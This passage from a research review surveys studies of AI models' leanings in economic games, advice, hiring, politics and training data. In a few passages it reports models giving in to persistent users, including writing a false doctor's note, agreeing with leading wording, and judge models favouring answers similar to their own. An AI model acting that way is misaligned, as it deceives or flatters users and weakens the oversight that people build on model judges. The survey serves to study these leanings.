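That ratio would probably be smaller with milder roles, because telling a model to be selfish comes close to telling it what to send. The sample is also smaller than the 600 to 700 results for each model in each role suggest, because those results came from only about 20 separate requests, each covering about 30 single-round games. The human players were 82 women from an earlier experiment.

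People also responded to their partners much more than the models did. In a six-round game, when a receiver returned 10 percentage points more, human senders raised their next transfer by about 14 points. Models without a role showed no such response as senders.

A system prompt is text that a vendor or developer places before the user's message, often without showing it to the user. Einwiller and colleagues tested eight models in the dictator game using different system prompts and ten neutral wordings of the task. Most models usually split the money equally. Short prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" made little difference, but a longer one written for DeepSeek's chatbot made several models more generous, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini. Results from an audit run without a product's system prompt may therefore not match how the product behaves.

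Gemini was also more generous when the money was in "BTC" than when it was in "Bitcoin", two names for the same currency. It gave away a larger share as the amount grew, whereas people tend to give a smaller one. Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3 stayed close to an equal split across all the wordings, amounts and units, so a single prompt would have shown their behavior reasonably well, but not Gemini's.

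### Altruism inside a model

In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B's internal activity that affect how much it gives away. They gave it two versions of the dictator game that differed in one word, calling the model either a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker. It gave away 49 per cent of the money when called generous, 22 per cent when called selfish, and 46 per cent when neither word was used.

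As a model reads a prompt, it produces long lists of numbers that mix many signals together. Zhang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks this activity down into separate features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. If h is the model's internal activity and dᵢ is the direction of feature i, the feature's score is

Aᵢ = (h(generous) − h(selfish)) · dᵢ.

A large score means the feature distinguishes the two prompts. The researchers repeated this with eight other pairs of prompts, using different amounts and wordings, and kept the 2,048 features that consistently distinguished the prompts in the same direction.

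A feature might respond to the word "generous" without affecting the decision, so the evidence up to this point showed only a correlation. To test for cause, the researchers kept the prompt the same and replaced the activity of selected features with the values recorded under the opposite prompt. The largest effect came from 328 features that were also relatively active in multi-step reasoning problems. Under the generous prompt, setting these features to their values from the selfish prompt cut giving by 10.3 percentage points. Doing the same with a random set of other candidate features of the same size cut it by only 0.6 points.

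The second test used the neutral prompt and added a combination of the features, f, directly to the model's activity:

h′ = h + αf.

In this formula, α sets the strength and direction of the push. The same f, taken from the dictator game, also changed the model's behaviour in other games. In the trust game, the model normally sent 16 per cent of its money, but it sent 43 per cent with α = 1 and 3 per cent with α = −1.

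The push might simply have made the model write higher or lower numbers. To check, Zhang and colleagues applied it to three arithmetic puzzles, and the answers hardly changed. This check is useful but limited, because a model may give the correct answer to a well-known puzzle such a high probability that a push has no effect. A question with an uncertain numerical answer, such as an estimate of a city's population, would be a harder test.

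The experiments are strong evidence that these features can change how much Llama 3.1 8B gives. They don't establish that the features produce its usual generosity, because artificially changing a feature can have effects that the feature doesn't have in normal use. The study also covers only one small model.

### Does play predict advice?

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, used the ultimatum game to compare how six models play with how they advise a player. In some prompts the model had to divide the money itself, and in others it advised a user on how much to offer. The amounts ranged from $10 to $10,000, and the other player was either a person or another AI.

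The table shows the average offer when the other player was a person, calculated from the study's regression results.

| Model | Offer when playing for itself | Offer it advised a user to make |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83% | 63% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 18% |
| Mistral 7B | 67% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 50% | 47% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 20% | 3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 18% | 4% |

All six models advised the user to offer less than they themselves offered when playing. Models that offered more also tended to recommend higher offers, with a rank correlation of 0.77, but six models are too few to be confident of that pattern. A model's own offer was a poor guide to the amount it would recommend. Llama 3.3 70B gave away nearly three-quarters of its own money but recommended an offer of 18 per cent.

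Much of the advice was also bad for the user. People often reject offers below 20 per cent, so a user who followed Gemma's or GPT-5 mini's advice would probably end up with nothing. Mistral and the smaller Llama advised giving away more than half, although people typically accept less. DeepSeek's suggested offer of 47 per cent was the closest to what human proposers offer.

The very high offers may reflect a fear of rejection rather than generosity, as Araujo and Uhlig conclude from the models' reasoning in another version of the paper. If a model makes a high offer because it overestimates how much people will demand, better information could correct that mistake.

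How a model plays one game can help predict how it plays another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimated how much weight models give to their own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. Estimates from standard economic choice tasks did not consistently predict how the models played in three group dilemmas, including a public-goods game, but estimates from one dilemma did help predict play in the others. Affonso, however, found that models that cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma did not demand less in bargaining.

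### What people expect from a model acting for them

In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) studied how generous people think a model should be with a user's money. They asked 1,153 people in Britain to rate every way of dividing £10 in the dictator game, from "very socially inappropriate" (−1) to "very socially appropriate" (+1). Some participants read that a person had made the decision, and others that the person had left it to a language model.

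Both groups considered an equal split the most appropriate. But participants rated the model lower for eight of the eleven possible splits, including the equal one, which scored about 0.2 points lower. They seem to have objected partly to the delegation itself, since the recipient of an equal split got £5 either way.

In a second experiment, 1,505 Americans rated how appropriate it was to reject offers in the ultimatum game. Their ratings did not differ significantly between rejections by a person and rejections by a model acting for someone. A model like GPT-4o, which accepts $1 out of $100, therefore accepts lower offers than public opinion requires.

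The participants earned a bonus for guessing the most common answer, so the ratings measure what people believe others find appropriate, not what clients want for themselves. A client might approve of equal splits in general and still want an adviser to get them the best possible deal. Advice also leaves the final decision to the client, unlike the delegation in these experiments.

Unlike a player in these games, an official dividing a public budget has none of their own money at stake. The official has to decide which division is fair to others, and models may judge that differently from people. In *Fair Like Us?* (2026), models applied a stricter standard than people when judging whether a division of goods was fair. When models saw only one person's share, the only kind of division most of them consistently called fair gave that person more than half the total value. No study appears to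 have had the same models play these games and then advise an official on a budget. Araujo and Uhlig compare play and advice directly, but only in the ultimatum game.

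## Which leanings are shared across vendors?

Models from different vendors leaned the same way more often in politics and hiring than in the economic games, where they often divided money very differently. Checking one model's advice by asking another adds little when both share the same leaning.

### How often would two models agree by chance?

Suppose two models assess the same policy proposals, and each recommends adopting 80 per cent of them. If their decisions are unrelated, both say yes to 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of the proposals and no to 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent, so they agree 68 per cent of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If the models actually agree 75 per cent of the time,

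κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.75 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.22.

Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, so these two models reach only about a fifth of the agreement possible beyond chance.

The gap between raw agreement and kappa can be much wider. In *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026), Jack, Lehman and colleagues at a company called Unusual asked models from OpenAI and Anthropic to recommend products. In 7,763 cases, neither vendor's models recommended a particular brand. For each vendor, the researchers recorded whether the brand had never come up, had appeared only in the search results, or had made it into the answer without a recommendation. The two vendors' results matched 95.1 per cent of the time, but kappa was only 0.29. For each vendor, the brand had never come up in at least 96 per cent of these cases, so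 chance alone would produce 93.0 per cent agreement.

The models also chose different brands. Of all the brands that either vendor's models recommended for a prompt, about 35 per cent were on both lists. Two runs of the same model overlapped by 50 to 61 per cent, so part of the disagreement between vendors is variation between runs.

Kappa can still mislead when some cases are easier than others. Suppose half the proposals are so good that both models always recommend them, and each model recommends 60 per cent of the rest. Each model then recommends 80 per cent overall, as before. They agree on all the good proposals and on 52 per cent of the others (0.6² + 0.4²), or 76 per cent of all proposals. That is more than the 75 per cent in the first example, even though neither model's decision helps predict the other's once we know how good the proposal is. A kappa of 0.22 may therefore mean only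 that both models reliably recommend good proposals.

### Do models make the same mistakes?

Two accurate models agree on many questions because both are right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore looks at questions that both models got wrong. It uses answers from 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, and from 349 models to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

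When two models both answered a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. Each question had three wrong answers, so random errors would match a third of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, wrong answers matched 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random errors.

Sharing a vendor raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm, and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6 points on Hugging Face. Accuracy mattered more on Helm. According to the study's regression, two models of average accuracy from different vendors would agree on about 60 per cent of their shared errors, or about 74 per cent if both were one standard deviation more accurate. Buying from two leading vendors may therefore provide less variety than buying from two weaker ones.

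Some models from different vendors made surprisingly similar errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

These results may have explanations other than a shared flaw. Strong models fail mainly on hard questions, which may have one especially plausible wrong answer. If the answer key is wrong, accurate models will all give the correct answer and be marked as making the same mistake.

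Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They then had nine models from four vendors grade other models' answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose answers to multiple-choice questions resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen 2.5 72B judged 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct but only 67 per cent of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama did better on the multiple-choice version of the test. An auditor therefore can't be sure of avoiding this bias by choosing a judge from another vendor.

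### A simulated job market

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models from five vendors rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. They rated 450 of these 1,800 combinations by hand and counted a model's difference from the human rating as its error. For two models of average accuracy from different vendors, the errors correlated at about 0.65. This probably overstates how alike the models are, because both errors are measured against the same human rating. If that rating is too low, both models' ratings will appear too high.

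The researchers then simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, 0.75²⁰ = 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When the employers used a mixture of models, about 20 per cent got none. If they all used the same model, their rankings would be identical and 75 per cent would get none.

Applicants get many more chances when employers use different models than when they all use the same one, but far fewer than they would if the decisions were independent. Some of the overlap in rejections may be justified, because a weak résumé should fail with most employers. Using models from different vendors made only a modest difference compared with using several models from one vendor.

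In another simulation, each employer could hire one person and each applicant could accept one offer. When every employer used the same model, applicants who found a job got one they liked better, because the top candidates received many offers and could choose among them. But the applicants people rated highest were less likely to find a job in this market than in the other simulated markets that used models. Employers did best with the latest model from each vendor because these models were more accurate, even though they were more alike than a random selection.

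### Shared flaws or hard questions?

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed both leaderboards. Nikhil Garg worked on this study as well as the one with Kim. The new analysis predicts how often each model should be right from its general ability and the difficulty of the item:

P(model j is right on item i) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ).

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the item is, aᵢ is how much ability matters for it, and Φ turns the total into a probability. The researchers subtracted these predictions from the actual results and measured the correlation between the differences for each pair of models. A positive correlation means that two models succeed and fail together more often than ability and difficulty predict.

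Adjusting for question difficulty removed most of the models' excess agreement on Helm, and some strong positive correlations became slightly negative. On this evidence, the models could be making independent errors on questions that are hard for all of them.

But this correction can hide a shared flaw, because the researchers have to estimate each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model had learned the same false belief, they would all fail questions about it, and the formula would count those questions as hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, they found almost no excess agreement. They found it only after adding other vendors' models, whose answers showed that some questions were hard mainly for OpenAI's models.

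No statistical test can settle in general which explanation is right. Jo and colleagues proved that a flexible enough formula can account for any pattern of agreement without assuming that the models influence or resemble each other in any further way. A researcher has to decide in advance what counts as ordinary agreement, such as agreement on questions that are easy for both models, and then check whether the result holds under other reasonable choices.

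One finding survived their checks. The models on Hugging Face formed two groups, which tended to match developer and model family rather than overall accuracy or strengths in particular subjects, so related models on that leaderboard share some errors. The models on Helm, which covers the best-known commercial ones, may be independent apart from their general ability, or they may all be too similar for the method to detect what they share. The figure of 60 per cent is therefore not enough to show that the leading vendors' models share flaws.

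This dispute matters less for leanings that auditors measure against an outside standard. In a paired-résumé audit, for example, each application appears under both names, so a difficult one cannot create a gap between groups. Models from several vendors that all favour the same group share a leaning, even if they disagree about individual applicants.

### Do models have the same ideas?

Most requests for advice have no single right answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on 100 open-ended requests, collecting 50 answers to each request from every model. An embedding model scored how similar the answers were, with 1 meaning the same meaning. Answers from different models to the same request had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models. Randomly paired answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

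Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to different requests are too easy a comparison, because they don't share a topic. They instead compared pairs of answers that responded to the same request but expressed different ideas. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as that of the least similar pairs of models in the original study. Between 20 and 32 per cent exceeded 0.8, the threshold Jiang and colleagues had used as a sign of convergence.

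Part of the effect remained. In the original data, answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as answers with different ideas did. Schaeffer and colleagues also partly reproduced the original study's best-known example. Jiang and colleagues had reported that metaphors about time fell into two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for such metaphors, 80.5 per cent of the answers mentioned a river, and the other images varied widely. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so the example exaggerates how alike models are in general. Neither study compared the models with people.

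*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models from more than twenty laboratories for single words, which made similarity scores unnecessary. Each model received 96 short requests, such as "Name a tree", eight times each. Oak made up 95 per cent of the answers for trees, and hammer made up 95 per cent for tools. In 28 of the 96 categories, one word accounted for at least 80 per cent of answers.

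The top answer averaged 63 per cent. It would have averaged 12 per cent if the models had picked among their own answers in proportion to how common each word is in ordinary text, so word frequency does not explain the result. The models' answers were also more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories with comparable human data. These results are the clearest evidence that models from different vendors share default choices, because they do not depend on a similarity threshold or a model acting as judge.

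The vendor's country made little difference to how unusual a model's answers were. Parikh measured this in bits, where each extra bit means the answers are half as common among the other models. Models from leading American vendors averaged 1.54 bits, and those from Chinese vendors averaged 1.59. Individual models ranged from 1.00 bits for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Microsoft's Phi-4.

A shared habit of saying "oak" when naming a tree, a choice with no consequences, does not show that models give the same advice. But the habit can persist even when it is a disadvantage. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), pairs of different models played games in which they had to choose either the same answer or different ones. They agreed less often when they had to differ, but the pairs that had agreed most without any incentive still agreed most.

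### The same test on dozens of models

Parikh's other tests are closer to advice. Most cost a few cents per model, according to Parikh's overview in *Low-Cost Assays*, so one person can repeat them whenever a vendor releases a new model.

Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models for a yes or no on 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat. Of these models, 103 agreed more with "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" than with "Luna is the better choice, right?", and the average gap across all 106 was 27 percentage points. Part of the gap exists because the "maybe" version is a weaker claim. That difference matters less when the question is whether the user should go with Luna, but the average gap for that version was still 21 points.

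The effect of "right?" itself was less uniform. Compared with the neutral question "Is Luna the better choice?", it raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's agreement by 4 points but lowered the newer GPT-6.1 Sol's by 28. Newer versions of Claude, Gemini, Grok and Qwen also resisted the user more than older ones, but DeepSeek's did not. Compared with "Should I go with Luna?", "right?" lowered agreement in both old and new models. An auditor who tried only one neutral wording could mistake an effect of the question for a difference between generations or vendors.

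The newer models still respond to some signs of what the user wants. When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna" before asking the question, agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models.

*Conduct Under Pressure* (Parikh, 2026) tested 60 models from 13 vendors with users who kept pushing over four messages. One user insisted that 5 × 9 is 54, another wanted a doctor's note for an illness they had not had, and a third wanted encouragement to quit their job and trade shares. Newer and more capable models gave in less often. The correlation between capability and the rate of giving in was about −0.64 in the original scenes and −0.69 in a second set.

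In the first set of scenes, the vendors did not differ significantly in how often their models gave in. In the second, Anthropic's models gave in 7 per cent of the time, xAI's 12 per cent, OpenAI's 38 per cent, Google's 44 per cent and Meta's 58 per cent. Most of that difference came from a single message in one scene, so these figures are a poor guide to how the vendors' models behave in general.

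How models responded varied more clearly by vendor. Anthropic's models tended to name the user's feelings, warn of the consequences and suggest an alternative. OpenAI's did less of all three. Google's more often mentioned being an AI, and Meta's tended to write the document when they should have refused.

When Parikh shuffled the vendor labels at random, vendor still appeared to explain about 16 per cent of the variation in a typical behaviour, because small groups of models differ by chance. With the real labels, vendor explained 57 per cent of the variation in naming the user's feelings, even without the ratings by Anthropic's own models. Six of the 17 behaviours differed by vendor in the original scenes, and four of those six differed again in the new scenes.

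The product built around a model can also change its behaviour. In coding tests in *Low-Cost Assays*, users insisted on something that the project's documentation contradicted. Gemini 3.5 Flash went along without mentioning the contradiction in three of six replies in Google's coding tool and in all six in another tool. A difference between two vendors' products may therefore come from the tool rather than the model.

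### Comparing the leanings

Combining audits can also create false differences between vendors. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites an experiment by Tonneau and colleagues with 14.8 million prompts, in which the size and even the direction of a bias depended on how the prompt signalled a person's group. If one team tests OpenAI's models with names and another tests Google's with explicit labels, their results may differ for that reason alone. Each row of the table therefore takes its direction and number of vendors from a single audit. The last two columns also draw on other studies.

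| Leaning | Audit | Vendors | Direction | Exceptions | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default political answers | Törnberg and Schimmel | 5 | Left of centre | Grok and Gemini in some other tests | Strong for US questions, mixed for real votes |
| Economic priorities | Chupilkin | 3 | Unemployment counts most | None among five models | Weak: old models, one scenario |
| Race in hiring | Gao and colleagues | 8 | Black names favoured, or no clear gap | GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names | Strong for this task, gaps small |
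| Sex in hiring | Gao and colleagues | At least 7 | Women usually favoured | GPT-3.5-turbo; salary advice favours men | Strong for hiring only |
| List order | Rozado | At least 4 | First candidate favoured | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Strong for forced choices |
| Self-preference | Xu and colleagues | 5 | Own summaries preferred to human ones | Weaker in small models | Fairly strong, cause unclear |
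| Financial risk | Sun and colleagues | 6 | Near the middle of the human range | Grok 4's rank changes with the task | Moderate: one model per vendor |
| Generosity in games | Li and Shirado | 4 | Usually gives more than people do | Llama 3.1 8B in another study | Moderate: depends on prompt and reasoning |

Some leanings have the same direction and a similar size in models from different vendors. In the résumé summary test, the five larger models preferred their own summaries to human ones by similar margins. The seven models that Bakshi and colleagues tested responded to a client's stated risk tolerance to a similar degree. In such cases, a client who consults a second vendor's model will probably get advice with a similar leaning.

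More often, models lean in the same direction but to different degrees. On the Political Compass Test, scored from −2 (left) to +2 (right), the six models in Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment ranged from −1.23 for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to −0.42 for Llama 4 Maverick. In Chupilkin's study, the weight that five models gave to unemployment varied more than threefold.

Models from most vendors also favoured Black names in hiring. Seven of the eight vendors had a model that clearly did so, and Grok, from the eighth, had a gap in the same direction that was small enough to be chance. The size of the gap also varied between models from the same vendor. Llama 3.1 8B favoured Black names by 3.01 points, while the larger Llama 3.3 70B had a gap of only 0.16 points, which could easily be chance.

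Gao and colleagues also report that models which favour one race more strongly tend to favour one gender more strongly, which would suggest a common origin. That pattern depends heavily on GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model that favoured both White names and men. Across nine of the later models, the correlation between the racial and gender gaps is about −0.16. A vendor that has removed one of these leanings may therefore not have removed the other.

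Finally, some tendencies are specific to a vendor. The clearest example is how models respond to a user who keeps pushing, because Parikh tested several models from each of ten vendors and found the same differences in new scenes. Grok's tougher positions on migration and crime in the Swedish study may be another example, but that study included only one Grok model. An auditor who tests one model per vendor cannot tell whether a tendency is common to the vendor's models or specific to the one tested, because models from the same vendor can differ greatly. GPT-5 Nano and GPT-5.4, for example, differed greatly in how often they cooperated in games.

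Even a unanimous result can come from the test itself. All six models in the Swedish study were nearest to the Social Democrats, but the distance measure tends to place models closer to parties with mild positions. Some margins were also tiny. Bruinsma and colleagues found that OpenAI's model was less than 0.001 closer to the Social Democrats than to the Centre Party, on a scale where the largest possible distance is 4. Testing more vendors' models in the same way would probably have put the same party nearest again, without adding evidence that the models favour it.

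## Where do the leanings come from?

Törnberg and Schimmel tested six models from five vendors, and all six leaned left by default, even though rival vendors train their models separately. Four causes could explain a shared leaning like this. They overlap, because a vendor also chooses the training text and the post-training, but each leads to a different prediction.

| Possible cause | What we should see if it is the main one |
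|---|---|
| The text models learn from | Models lean the same way as their text, even before post-training |
| Post-training | The leaning appears or changes during post-training |
| Deliberate choices by the vendor | Vendors' models differ, even in the same country and language |
| Training on other models' answers | A model leans the same way as the model whose answers it learned from |

A model can also pick up a leaning from the web pages it reads while answering, as probably happened with the voting advice in Japan.

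### The text models learn from

In an early experiment, Feng, Park and colleagues (*From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, 2023) gave the older models RoBERTa and GPT-2 extra training on left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from Reddit or news sites. Training on left- or right-leaning text generally moved the models in the same direction on the Political Compass Test. On the test's social scale, which runs from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative), left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa from 2.97 to −3.03. Most shifts were much smaller, and news articles moved RoBERTa's social score by 0.64 points on average.

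Feng and colleagues then turned the RoBERTa versions into detectors of hate speech and misinformation. The detectors had similar overall accuracy, but they performed differently depending on which group the hate speech targeted and which source the misinformation came from.

This shows that text can cause a leaning, but not that vendors' actual training data does. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, examined the training data of three open models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, chosen because their data do not overlap. They used two language models to classify a large sample of documents from each dataset as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

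| Dataset | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pre-training OLMo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Late pre-training of OLMo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pre-training Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pre-training Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Dolci SFT | Post-training OLMo 3 on example answers | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
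| Dolci DPO | Post-training OLMo 3 on preferred answers | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in all six datasets. The true imbalance may be larger, because the models that sorted the documents missed more left-leaning than right-leaning articles when tested on news.

Ceron and colleagues also compared the data with the models' answers on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare. The average correlation was 0.88, and OLMo 3 already leaned in the same direction before post-training. However, the four pre-training datasets also resemble one another, with an average correlation of 0.96. If a model's answers have a correlation of 0.92 with its own data, as OLMo 3's did with Dolma 3, their correlation with another dataset that similar must be at least

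0.92 × 0.96 − √((1 − 0.92²)(1 − 0.96²)) ≈ 0.77.

Developers who collected text separately ended up with datasets that have much the same political mix, which could explain why their models lean alike. A model's answers would therefore match a rival's training data well too, so the correlation between its answers and its own data is weak evidence that the data caused its views.

### Do larger models lean further left?

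In *Large Means Left* (2025), Exler, Schutera and colleagues gave downloadable models the 38 statements of the Wahl-O-Mat, Germany's official voting-advice quiz. They used each model's agreement with the five main parliamentary parties to fill an imaginary parliament, then calculated the average left-right position of its seats. On average, models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) were 9 per cent left of centre, compared with 14 per cent for models with 32 billion and 22 per cent for the largest.

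A model that answered at random would score near the centre here, as in the tests by Debevc and colleagues. Small models may therefore look moderate only because their answers are less consistent. The larger post-trained models mostly landed on the libertarian left in those tests too. Size may make a leaning easier to measure without causing it.

### How much can post-training change?

When a vendor rewards some answers over others, the model still starts from what it learned in pre-training. In theory, the trained model gives answer y to prompt x with probability

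π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y)) / Z.

Here π₀ is the probability before this training, r is the reward, β sets how strongly the reward counts, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a model gives a left-leaning answer 80 per cent of the time and a right-leaning one 20 per cent, and the reward doubles the relative weight of the right-leaning answer. The odds of a left-leaning answer fall from 4:1 to 2:1, so the model still gives one 67 per cent of the time.

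The reward can carry its own leaning. It usually comes from a reward model, which is a language model further trained on human choices to score answers. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Those built on Llama gave higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and those built on Gemma gave higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love". The difference remained when both kinds learned from the same human choices, so the human raters cannot have caused it.

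Training on example answers can change a model's positions quickly. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models on one of two public datasets and tracked their answers to 550 questions about values. In the smaller Llama model, WildChat, a dataset of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised the share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, and the share peaked within the first 9 per cent of training. Alpaca, a dataset of machine-written tasks, raised the share of answers in favour of immigration by 15 points and hardly changed the share of neutral ones. Later training on preferred answers usually had less effect, because the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets express nearly the same values.

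Post-training can also exaggerate an imbalance in its data. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, took survey questions on which the majorities of two groups disagree, such as Democrats and Republicans. They trained three base models on 11 mixtures of the two groups' answers, from none to all of one group's, and measured agreement with the first group as

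A = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions on which the model gives each group's majority answer. If 70 per cent of the training examples gave the Democrats' answer, A for Democrats typically came out above 0.7. One might suspect that this is only because a model that always picks its most likely answer turns a 70 per cent majority into 100 per cent. But the effect remained when Liu and colleagues used the models' full probabilities, and also when they mixed in ordinary tasks. It was weaker when the models reasoned before answering.

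Ceron and colleagues found that left-leaning documents make up 64 per cent of the political documents in Dolma 3 and 86 per cent of those in OLMo 3's example answers. If real post-training amplifies imbalances as the experiment above did, the finished model could lean further left than either dataset.

### Neutral answers and forced choices

Post-training also makes models more neutral. In *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), a test based on politicians' social media posts, post-training raised the share of neutral answers from 3.1 to 22.1 per cent for Gemma 3 12B, from 5.1 to 16.2 per cent for Qwen 2.5 14B, and from zero to 11.4 per cent for a Llama model.

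In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B complete 84 sentences before and after post-training. Before post-training, the model took sides, but not always the same one. It wrote that abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege" and that Medicare for All would "be a disaster for the American people". After post-training, it described the proposals or listed arguments on both sides.

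Tam also measured the model's internal activity along a direction that separates tweets by Republican and Democratic members of Congress. Post-training narrowed the range of scores from 1.75 to 0.40 but did not remove the direction. Tam concludes that partisan knowledge remains in the model but no longer affects its answers. The comparison is imperfect because Tam found the direction in the post-trained model, and it may represent something different in the model before post-training.

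Tam suggests that the left lean found in other studies may come from questionnaires that force a model to choose. Forced choice cannot be the whole explanation, because two-thirds of GPT-5.5's free-form answers to realistic political questions were left of centre.

### Does training for truth push models left?

*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon et al., 2024) reports that earlier research found base models were further to the right and moved left after post-training. OLMo 3, however, leaned left from the start. To test whether training for truthfulness could cause a shift to the left, Fulay and colleagues trained reward models of three sizes on four datasets of true and false statements, then had them score 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics.

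The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, and the gap was usually bigger in larger models. Political content in the datasets cannot explain this, because the researchers had removed the little they found. Differences in writing style seemed to explain the result for only one dataset.

The reward models favoured the left on climate, energy and trade unions, but the right on taxes. The left-leaning statements on climate may match the evidence more often, but whether unions deserve more power is partly a question of values. GPT-3.5 wrote all the political statements, so it may also have made one side sound more factual.

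### Does post-training make models cautious with money?

In *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) trained a Mistral model on three quarters of a set of about 180 examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers, and kept the rest for testing. Before and after the training, they gave the model $10 and asked how much it would stake on an even chance of doubling the stake or losing it. The average stake fell from $6.98 to $1.82. Training on only the harmless or only the helpful examples lowered it to about $5.

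These amounts do not show that the trained model was too cautious. The gamble returns exactly the stake on average, so anyone even slightly risk-averse should stake nothing. A second test is more relevant to investors because the choice was between American stocks and government bonds. After training on all three kinds of example, the proportion of money in stocks fell from 54 to 35 per cent with average returns from outside recessions, and from 43 to 4 per cent with returns from recessions.

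The experiment is good evidence that post-training can change a model's attitude to risk, even when the examples are not about money. But the main results come from one small model and very few examples. Ouyang and colleagues also report weaker effects in ChatGPT, which had already been through extensive post-training. Finished models also differ widely in caution. Among 30 models given the same $10 gamble without this extra training, the average stake ranged from $0.71 for the chat version of Llama 2 70B to the full $10 for a small model based on Baichuan. The newer GPT-5.2 recommended stocks to almost everyone in the simulation by Choukhmane and colleagues.

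### What vendors choose

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. Each model then rated how favourable its own description was, from a prompt that didn't identify the author. American models answering in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while Chinese models answering in Chinese were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

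That comparison combines the effects of the vendor's country and the language, but models from the same country also differed when they answered in the same language. Google's Gemini was more favourable than xAI's Grok to figures with progressive values and less favourable to those who stressed national sovereignty. Alibaba's and Baidu's models also differed from each other. A shared language and body of text cannot explain such gaps, though each vendor's selection from that text could. Buyl and colleagues did not identify the causes because most vendors reveal too little about how they train their models.

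Exler and colleagues found no clear effect of a model's country of origin, but they compared only one pair, the Chinese DeepSeek R1 and the American Simplescaling S1, whose scores differed by 1.8 percentage points. S1 is a fine-tuned version of Qwen, a Chinese model from Alibaba, so it represents American models poorly.

At least one vendor, Anthropic, has described how it deliberately shapes its model's leanings. It introduced "character training" with Claude 3 and has since explained that this training rewards answers that fit written traits, including political even-handedness. It also puts instructions on even-handedness in Claude's system prompt and reports that these can make a substantial difference. Vendors have commercial reasons to make such changes. Fortune (2025) reported that President Trump signed an order in July 2025 that bars federal agencies from buying AI systems that sacrifice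 accuracy to "ideological agendas". Anthropic says it began training for even-handedness in early 2024, before the order.

### Learning from other models

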